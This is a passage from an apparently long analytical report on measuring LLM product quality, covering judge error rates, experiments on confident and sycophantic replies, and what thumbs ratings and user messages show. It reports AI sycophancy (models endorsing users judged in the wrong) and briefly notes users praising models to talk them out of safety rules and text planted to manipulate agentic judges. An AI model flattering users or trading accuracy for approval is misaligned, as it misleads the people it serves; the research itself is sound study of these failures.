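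A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the comment. For the larger model's revisions of damaged answers, it preferred the one written without feedback 38% of the time and the one written with feedback 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. This preference alone doesn't show that Gemini judged wrongly, because both revisions had usually fixed the fault and the one written without feedback might have been better in other ways.

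So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the fault and the other revision had not. In those cases, the judge should have chosen the corrected answer every time.

| Source of the fault | Model that revised | Cases | Judge chose the corrected answer | Judge chose the uncorrected answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate damage | Larger | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
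| Deliberate damage | Smaller | 574 | 80.9% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could recognize the faults when they were the only difference between two answers. It chose the original over the damaged version 97–99% of the time. After two rewrites, the answers also differed in wording, structure and format, and those differences seem to have masked the fault. Revisions made without feedback contained relatively more stylistic edits and fewer substantive corrections.

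Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect a second cause, which is that models judge poorly when they could not have fixed the answer themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose correctly in 88% of the cases it could fix alone and in 72% of those it needed the comment to fix. This would explain the contrast in the table, because faults that the smaller model could not fix alone were often still easy for the judge, while those that the larger model could not fix alone were more likely to be hard for the judge too. Cases like these are a small part of a typical test set, but they include the ones where a judge would be most useful.

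The results on deliberate damage are fairly reliable. An LLM that was given the comment labeled whether each revision had fixed the fault, and its labels agreed well with human checks (kappa 0.81). On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24 in a sample of 63, so many of those labels may be wrong, and the 34% and 54% figures are rough estimates at best.

The real complaints are also an imperfect test, because a revision counted as a success if it addressed what the user had said, and users can be mistaken. If a customer wrongly insists that the warranty covers water damage, a revision that agrees could count as the fix, and a judge that preferred the unchanged answer would be right. The researchers filtered out purely subjective complaints, but they acknowledge that addressing a complaint does not guarantee solving the problem. Annotators found the long, technical answers too hard to compare,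 so the researchers did not have people make the same pairwise choices. It is therefore unclear how much better a human reviewer would have done.

### Correcting a pass rate for judge error

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the pass rate. Let g be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The overall pass rate P is:

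P = g × t + (1 − g) × f

Solving for g gives:

g = (P − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the overall pass rate is 84%. Then g, the share of answers that are right, is (0.84 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 90%. If the wrong answers become more persuasive and the judge passes 60% of them, the same overall pass rate gives a g of (0.84 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or 80%.

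| Out of 1,000 answers | Ordinary errors | Persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 800 |
| Right answers the judge passes | 810 | 720 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers the judge passes | 30 | 120 |
| Pass rate | 84% | 84% |

The number of wrong answers has doubled without any change on the dashboard. The pass rate can even go up. If the second version were right 85% of the time, its pass rate would be 85.5%, and the team would probably release it as an improvement on a version that was right 90% of the time.

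Real judges can be much more lenient than this. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that LLMs had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most judges passed more than 96% of valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If the share of valid comments fell from 92.5% to 80%, such a judge's pass rate would fall by less than three percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also rejected about 16% of valid ones. All 14 models are now old, and the task was hard because the judge had to work out what a student had intended.

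Combining the judges helped only somewhat. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four judges marked it invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still passing 95.5% of valid ones.

Jain and colleagues got better results by estimating each judge's t and f from human labels, using the first equation above. With five labeled sets of outputs, their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. Their method assumes that t and f are the same for every model's outputs, which they call a strong assumption. This assumption fails in the case in the table, where a new version makes more persuasive errors.

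Estimating both rates again for every version takes many labels. If 10% of answers are wrong, people would have to label about 800 random answers to find 80 wrong ones, and 80 are enough to estimate an f of 30% only to within about ten points. The same 800 labels would give the share of right answers to within about two points without a judge. The correction saves work mainly when a team reuses the rates, so the team needs an easy way to notice when they have changed.

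Checking a random sample of the answers that the judge passed would do this. In a sample of 200, a reviewer would expect to find about 7 wrong answers in the case shown in the table's first column and about 29 in the case shown in the second. Headway and some of the agent teams described earlier already review such samples.

### The case for judges, with references and human labels

No team can have experts read every conversation, but an LLM judge can grade them all. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 judges cost $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments, less than the range Commey gives. A newer kind of model that returns only a probability for each option was 37 times cheaper still, but more biased.

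Judges are also very accurate on some tasks, and they seem to have improved much more at spotting errors than at predicting people's preferences. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the best two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the labels on about 96% of items in JudgeBench, a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, the newer models agreed with about 85% of the labels, compared with 83% for GPT-4o.

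Norman and colleagues point out that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably does not explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if people preferred the first and second answers equally often. The 85% also excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them, and judges may handle ties badly. Judge rankings also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a team cannot choose a judge for its own product from someone else's leaderboard.

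Human labels also have limits. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reexamined three benchmarks and found that raters reached only low consensus on 3% to 50% of the items. A judge cannot match a label that the raters dispute, and raters also have biases. But these limits do not explain every failure by a judge. In one of the benchmarks, on summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters significantly less than they agreed with each other, even on the items where they largely agreed.

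Reference answers can make an LLM judge strict about errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge was given the official answers to legal questions and graded other answers to them. Its grades agreed with people's on 88.3% of the answers. It passed only about 3% of the wrong answers, but also rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were less specific than the official answer. It therefore understated quality, passing 62% of the answers when people considered 72% correct. For a product where errors are costly, rejecting some right answers is better than passing wrong ones. The study did not test the judge without the official answers, so it does not show how much of this strictness came from them.

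*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave two LLM judges from different companies verified solutions to a graduate economics exam. The judges agreed on 97.6% of 2,634 responses, with a kappa of 0.95. This shows that judges rarely disagree when they have a clear reference, although both could still make the same mistake.

LLM scorers also resist some tricks that worked on older software. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that duplicating text generally lowered the marks from an LLM-based scoring system, whereas it had raised them in earlier systems. Simple vocabulary and a modest number of spelling errors had little effect on the LLM-based system's marks.

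Human labels also improve a judge by showing its makers where its instructions are wrong. Shopify's revisions of its judges are the clearest example among the company reports. This works only if the labeled examples include enough wrong answers.

### Judges that run checks

Reference answers help only if someone has written them, and some facts are in neither the conversation nor the reference. For example, a judge needs access to the payment system to confirm that a refund went through.

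*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) reviews systems of this kind, often called agentic judges. An agentic judge carries out checks, records the results and bases its verdict on them. Some follow a fixed sequence, while others choose each check based on the last result. A judge of generated code might run the program, read the error message and then inspect the file responsible. Among 34 tool-using judges classified in the survey, running code and searching for information were the most common methods. Other judges question a model about an image or have several LLMs argue opposing positions before one decides.

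The measured benefits of agentic judges are uneven so far. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three models trained to reason about answers without running checks, on three benchmarks of paired answers. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge, which can run code, scored 83.7%, while the best model without tools scored 73.9%. The other four agentic judges scored between 50% and 67%, below all three models without tools. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 66.7%, about level with the best model without tools (67.7%), and the other agentic judges scored 52% or less.

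These comparisons are not a fair test of tools. The systems used different underlying models, nearly all small, and only some were specially trained as judges. Most also scored far below the 96% that the best general models reached on JudgeBench without any tools, although Norman and colleagues used a different selection of its items. More importantly, the benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of texts, so a judge gains little from looking up a refund or opening a live web page. You and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure whether gathering evidence makes verdicts more reliable.

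A judge that runs checks can make new mistakes, such as searching for the wrong claim, relying on a poor source or misreading a result, and You and colleagues warn that its verdict may then look well supported. Web pages and files can also contain text written to manipulate the judge. Each check adds cost and delay, which matters to a team that wants to grade live traffic. A company could limit the expense by having an ordinary judge read every conversation and running checks only on those that contain a factual claim or a completed action, such as a refund, plus a random sample of the rest.

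## Experiments with people: which answers win approval

Companies usually tune an LLM judge until it agrees with human ratings, so it can pick up any biases in those ratings. People rate most reliably when they can check an answer. A developer can run a piece of code, but a customer who asks whether a warranty covers water damage usually doesn't know the answer. They may approve of a reply because it sounded sure, gave a long explanation or agreed with them. Researchers can separate these influences by controlling which reply each person sees.

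### What readers learn from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in an answer with a reader's confidence in the same answer. The model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. The reader's confidence was their estimate of the chance that the answer was right, made after reading the model's explanation. In an illustrative example, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

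The 301 participants each saw 40 questions. Some read GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and others read a version of GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. If readers are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. For all three models, readers' calibration error was much larger than the model's own.

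On the exam questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. As a result, GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%, and participants could reasonably have expected better.

A second result does not depend on how hard the questions were overall. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the measure that Janiak and colleagues applied to hallucination detectors. The models' own confidence scored 0.75–0.78, while readers' confidence scored 0.59–0.60, not far above guessing. The models' confidence scores contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that their explanations did not convey to readers.

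In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and how long they were. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Readers trusted answers more when the wording was more certain or the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them spot errors. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, which is no real difference.

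So if a support team edits its prompt to produce fuller explanations and its ratings rise, the team can't conclude that the answers have become more accurate.

Readers did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

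It did not improve participants' own answers. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful when the user can get help elsewhere, such as from a human agent.

### Whether raters mark down doubt

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive the outputs were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgments when they marked errors, so a company can't remove the bias just by replacing "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Does this answer contain a mistake?" Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency.

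Steyvers and colleagues provide newer evidence that doubtful wording lowers trust, but trust is not quite the same as approval. A reader might think a hedged answer is less likely to be right and still appreciate the warning. Nahar, Lee and colleagues measured satisfaction, but with refusals, which give the user no answer.

Neither experiment compared how satisfied people were with two replies that gave the same answer, where only one admitted doubt. Raters probably score the one that admits doubt lower, but how much lower is unclear. A team could measure the difference for its own product by writing 50 such pairs and asking customers to rate them.

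Confident advice can also keep people from recognizing that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were given difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to this advice cut the rate of declining from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, and nearly doubled participants' confidence. The effect on declining held whether participants had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

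Most advice from a real product is right, so these figures are a poor guide to the average effect of that advice. They do show what may happen when a product confidently gives a wrong answer. Users who have just become more sure of a false answer have little reason to click thumbs-down.

### How often models side with the user

Sycophancy includes endorsing a user's actions as well as agreeing with their factual claims. If someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the assistant replies, "You did what's right for you," the reply contradicts the user's statement but endorses what they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. They measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, by having an LLM judge label whether each reply endorsed the user's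 action.

| Requests | Number | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
| Reddit posts whose writer other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | Not given | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarize this as models affirming users 49% more often than people do. The figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. Models would then affirm users in about 87% of general requests for advice, compared with 39% for people.

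The rates for advice requests and harmful acts count only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, 885 replies to advice requests and 1,432 replies to statements about harmful acts did so. Most replies gave no clear verdict, so the 47% in the last row corresponds to roughly a tenth of all the statements about harmful acts. The Reddit figure doesn't have this problem and is the most convincing of the three. Several of the models are now old, so current products may do better or worse.

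### How approval of the user changes ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such replies affect the person who receives them. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a Reddit dispute whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that likewise either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

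The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality rating of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
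| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to approving replies, which also left them less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one.

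Approving replies may not account for all of the difference, because disapproving replies may have persuaded some people to apologize. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, partly because readers often took attempts at neutrality as approval. In the participants' own disputes, nobody established who was at fault, so some of those who refused to apologize may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong.

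Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. They had a second model remove any leftover praise from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeing chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did, or make them less willing to consider that person's point of view. This somewhat supports the idea that disapproval explains part of the earlier result.

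### Agreeing, challenging and default chatbots

In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026) describes the design and results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees").

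People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. But people may just have more to write when someone disagrees with them. As Lee notes, the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

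The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. If this holds for other products, a team that gives its assistant no instructions about disagreement is already releasing something close to a validating assistant. A new prompt telling the assistant to question users' assumptions would then be at a disadvantage in any comparison based on how much people enjoyed the conversation. Lee reports only the direction of these effects, so the size of that disadvantage is hard to judge.

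### Three readings of the preference

People may prefer agreeable or confident answers because they wrongly believe those answers are better. They may instead know the answers are no better, but value being affirmed for its own sake. Or they may be rating how the conversation feels now, without considering what will happen later. A company would need a different remedy in each case.

There is good evidence of some deception. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and approving replies influenced people more when they saw the adviser as objective. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports three further experiments in which people considered agreeing chatbots unbiased and disagreeing ones highly biased. The effect of longer explanations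 also fits this reading, since they made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

But deception cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues, people rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, yet still preferred the false answers to refusals. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less when they were rewarded for correct answers and penalized for wrong ones. With these incentives, they also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. So part of the problem was carelessness, which higher stakes can reduce.

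Warmth could mean a friendly tone or a feeling of being understood, and the experiments give different results for the two. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, humanlike style and others in a neutral, machinelike one. The style did not significantly affect quality ratings or people's wish to return, so a friendly tone does not explain the preference for approving replies.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave their chatbots identical instructions about tone and varied only how the chatbots responded to the user's views. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeing or a neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The table gives each difference in ratings as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts this into the chance that a random person from the agreeing group gave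 a higher rating than a random person from the neutral group, assuming both groups' ratings follow bell curves with equal spread.

| Kind of support | Cohen's d | Chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and recognition of strengths | 0.73 | 70% |
| Understanding and care | 0.54 | 65% |
| Confidence about what to do next | 0.39 | 61% |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07, not significant | 52% |

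People felt more supported by the agreeing chatbot, but they didn't think it gave them better advice. If they had preferred it because they overestimated its advice, the last row should have shown a clear difference.

In a second experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot. They were more likely than people who chose either of the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Stated reasons can be incomplete, but the two experiments together are the best evidence that people value being affirmed for its own sake, at least in conversations about personal problems.

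The published statistics imply that 125 and 102 people chose the other two chatbots. If removing one option left the ratio between the other two unchanged, about 70% of people would choose the agreeing chatbot over either alternative. This preference is stronger than the 60% assumed in the earlier example of how training amplifies agreement.

Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether their judgments reflect only the immediate experience. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. Participants consistently found the agreeing chatbot more helpful than the others and felt increasingly understood by it. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).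 They also did no better than the neutral group on intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them.

So ratings of each session stayed high while something the participants cared about got worse. But the difference was small and came from a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory. The study also did not ask participants to rate the advice again after they had acted on it. An experiment that collected one rating immediately and another after the outcome was known would test this reading directly. Without one, the reading is plausible but has less support than the other two.

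For factual questions, deception seems to be the larger problem, and giving raters the source document should help. The source document may help less with personal advice, because people can recognize that a chatbot that agrees with them gives no better advice and still want to keep talking to it.

### When people prefer something else

In the experiment with 500 people, 227 preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot to the agreeing one. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the agreeing one to say their choice gave the most objective advice. Ibrahim and colleagues asked another group what they wanted before any conversation. These people valued understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from AI, but for practical advice the source made no significant difference. What people say they want from an AI system can therefore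 differ from what they approve of during a conversation.

The ranking also depends on what the researchers ask.

| Question | Replies compared | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| How good was the reply? | Approving and disapproving | Approving |
| How helpful was the conversation? | Agreeing, neutral and challenging | Agreeing |
| How much practical advice and new perspective did you get? | Agreeing and neutral | No significant difference |
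| How much did you learn? | Validating and challenging | Challenging |

Responses to "Was this helpful?", a common question under an assistant's answer, seem to reflect both how understood users feel and how valuable the advice is. A team that wants to evaluate the advice would do better to ask about it directly. Asking users whether they learned something can also mislead, because people may feel they have learned from an explanation that is detailed but false.

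Teams could also ask someone other than the user to rate the answer. The Reddit users, who had no personal stake in the disputes, sided against people whom the models often endorsed. But participants who only imagined being in those disputes rated approving replies higher. A company that tells its annotators to put themselves in the customer's position might therefore reintroduce the bias. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the Reddit users judged the behavior and the participants judged a reply to it.

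Most participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues lacked the specialist knowledge to check what they read, so experts should be better than the public at detecting false answers. But experts are expensive, and they also make mistakes, as LinkedIn found when it rechecked its labels. They may still be the best raters for a company whose users can't tell when an answer is wrong.

### Short sessions and paid participants

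Most of these experiments lasted one session. The 500 people who chose between chatbots had exchanged only three messages with each. A style that is pleasant for three messages might become irritating after a month. In the three-week study, however, the agreeing chatbot kept its advantage.

Participants also had less to lose than real users. Steyvers and colleagues paid people about $12 an hour and told those who saw trivia questions not to look up the answers. A customer who relies on a false statement about a warranty may lose the price of a phone. The experiments with rewards and penalties showed that higher stakes can make people more careful. Cheng and colleagues also found smaller effects when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, though the smaller effects were still large enough to influence a comparison between two versions of a product.

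Payment also makes it hard to study whether people come back. About 84% of those assigned a chatbot in the three-week study completed all 12 conversations, but they earned a $10 bonus for doing so. The study can't show how many would have abandoned a challenging chatbot without the bonus. Asking people whether they would use a product again doesn't settle the question either, because those who say yes may not return.

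The experiments on agreement took place mainly in the United States and concerned personal problems, where people may largely want to be understood. For the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Someone asking about a late refund may care less about validation and more about the money. Ratings and return visits from live products can show how such users behave, but nobody controls which answers are true in those products.

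## Records of deployed systems: what thumbs ratings and return visits show

Most users of a real product ignore the rating buttons, whereas participants in an experiment rate answers because researchers ask them to. An approval rate of 90% in a live product therefore describes only the users who clicked. The advantage of live records is that these users asked their own questions and had a stake in the answers.

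### How many users rate answers

A common claim is that 1–3% of users leave a thumbs rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) takes the figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The only source *DRIFT* cites in the same sentence is a May 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a company that helps businesses collect feedback on their LLM products. A later announcement of a talk by a Nebuly employee, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), gives the share as less than 1%. tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026) gives 1–3%, but as a share of interactions instead of users, and names no source.

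The share of users who rate answers can be very different from the share of answers that get rated. Suppose every user receives 50 answers and has a 2% chance of rating each one. Then 2% of answers get a rating, but about 64% of users rate at least one. If instead 2% of users each rate one answer and the rest rate none, only 0.04% of answers get a rating.

Better-documented figures also differ in what they count. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people react with a heart to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about the feedback buttons.

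| Product | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Messages that received a heart | About 0.1% |
| Maven's health assistant | Conversations with a thumbs rating | Under 5% |
| ChatGPT | Survey respondents who said they had ever given a thumbs rating | About 76% |

The 76% is inferred from the survey's published percentages. Of the people who had rated answers, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the other rows, even though one visit can include many answers. People may overstate how often they click, and a survey about feedback buttons may attract those who use them.

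It is also unclear which users click. tianpan.co describes two groups: enthusiasts who want to improve the product and people who have just seen it fail badly. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring LLM applications, tells customers that ratings are "rare and skewed toward unhappy users". But the skew probably depends on the button and the product. Meta AI's users have to press and hold a message to leave a heart. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and that users often leave one as a friendly goodbye. A team that assumed its raters were mostly unhappy would misread such data.

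### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong, and users notice 300 of the errors. Ten percent of those who notice an error click thumbs-down, and 2% of everyone else clicks thumbs-up. After an update, the assistant gives 1,500 wrong answers, but they are more persuasive and users notice only 150.

| | Before the update | After the update |
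|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors that users notice | 300 | 150 |
| Thumbs-down | 30 | 15 |
| Thumbs-up | 194 | 197 |
| Approval (thumbs-up as a share of ratings) | 87% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |

Approval rises by six points while accuracy falls by five. If users notice n errors, they give 0.02 × (10,000 − n) thumbs-up and 0.10 × n thumbs-down. Neither formula includes the total number of errors, so the assistant could give another thousand wrong answers without changing its approval rate, as long as nobody noticed them.

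A standard significance test would not keep the team from wrongly concluding that quality improved. With 224 ratings before the update and 212 after it, the rise in approval is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test correctly shows that approval rose, but it doesn't measure quality.

Getting more users to rate answers would not help much either. If every user rated every answer, clicking thumbs-down when they noticed an error and thumbs-up otherwise, approval would rise from 97% to 98.5%. Higher response rates correct for differences between users who rate and users who don't, but users in both groups still can't report errors they don't notice.

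A team could detect the decline by checking random answers against a reliable source. By the formula for comparing two proportions, it would need to check nearly 700 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. Reading only the answers with a thumbs-down would take much less work, but the team would see half as many errors after the update as before.

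The example assumes that users who miss an error are as likely to click thumbs-up as users who get a right answer. This is fairly plausible, because readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones and trusted longer explanations more.

### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Few users click a thumbs rating, so some companies also judge an answer by what the user writes next, such as "That's not what I asked." In 2025 OpenAI used an LLM to classify interactions with ChatGPT as good, bad or unclear, based on the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025.

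The ratio was above 7 for self-expression, which includes small talk and conversations about relationships, but only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for making or analyzing images and other media. ChatGPT may have been worse at images and code. Another possible reason is that users can see at once when a picture has the wrong number of people or a program crashes, but may not find out for months that advice about a relationship was bad. Because the ratio differs by topic, a shift toward small talk from one month to the next would raise the overall ratio even if no answer improved.

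OpenAI's labels are uncertain. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's study, reports that OpenAI validated this classifier on 149 conversations and that human raters agreed with a kappa of only 0.13. Shopify's experts, by comparison, reached 0.69 when they rated answers. If people can barely agree on whether a user sounds satisfied, comparing a classifier with their ratings can't show that it is accurate. A change over time may still be informative if the classifier keeps making the same mistakes.

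Wang and colleagues found the opposite balance using labels from *WildFeedback* (2024), which covers conversations from WildChat, where people got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. Of 88,920 conversations, 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction, a good-to-bad ratio of about 0.4, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's. Both results could be right, since the users, models and units of counting all differed, but a team could not use either ratio as a baseline for its own product.

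The labeling rules may explain some of the gap. GPT-4 derived the *WildFeedback* rules from conversations that users had rated with thumbs, so any bias in who clicks can carry over to conversations that nobody rated. The signs of satisfaction include thanking the assistant, sharing personal details and following its suggestions, so a customer who follows wrong instructions for returning a phone would count as satisfied. The signs of dissatisfaction are more useful for finding errors, since *WildFeedback* traces many of them to factual problems. But users can only complain about the factual problems they notice.

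A user's next message helps show whether the previous reply satisfied them. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), adding that message raised a classifier's balanced accuracy at detecting satisfaction from about 75% to 95% on a dataset whose users had to explain what was wrong with bad replies. Ordinary users did not have to explain, and for them the gain was much smaller, from 65 to 71 on a balanced F1 score out of 100. A classifier that works well on a test set of detailed complaints may do much worse on customers who just type "ok" or leave.

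Researchers can avoid guessing what silent users think by asking people to react to every answer. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) did this, and 69% to 76% of reactions were explicit affirmation, depending on the topic. This suggests that most silent users are content, at least when their experience resembles that of people doing a ten-minute research task. It does not show that the affirmed answers were correct.

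### What users praise and complain about

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two sets of logs, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which comes from a website where people go to compare models. The researchers labeled the user messages in 109 conversations. More than half of the later messages in a conversation contained feedback, such as a correction or a rephrased request, but praise was rare.

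Finding feedback automatically was much harder. GPT-4o-mini, even with examples in its prompt, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. A company that counted complaints this way would miss most of them, and a change in the count could come from users phrasing their complaints differently.

In both datasets, the requests that led to positive feedback were also slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Some users in LMSYS were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage it. Han and colleagues saw something similar at Meta, where a model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Similarly, a customer might thank a support assistant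 for promising a refund that the policy forbids.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about. One set of rewrites used the content of the complaint, another started from the original question alone, and the researchers then trained models on the results. Using the complaint helped on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones.

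It is hard to decide what counts as an improvement. On LMSYS, a reward model given the user's complaint preferred the rewrite based on it 48% of the time, about as often as the rewrite made from scratch. When the reward model was not given the complaint, this fell to 19%. The complaint may have reflected one person's wishes, so that an answer satisfying them looks worse to anyone else. Or the reward model may have missed a real correction, as the judge often did in the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. These scores can't show which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for whether a team should train on complaints.

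Wang and colleagues had more success on WildBench. They trained models to prefer a new answer over one that had drawn a complaint. After two rounds on the full set of complaints, a small model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Two rounds of training the same model to imitate answers that had satisfied users instead lowered its score to 37.9. The methods differed in other ways, including how many conversations they used, so the comparison does not prove that complaints are better training material than praise. It does show that the result depends heavily on how a team uses the feedback, and that conversations with satisfied users are not necessarily good examples to copy.

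### Mouse and eye movements

Chang and colleagues looked for signals from users who neither click nor complain. They asked 59 online workers to question LLMs about topics the workers had heard of but did not know well. The website recorded the workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 cases, workers compared two answers side by side.

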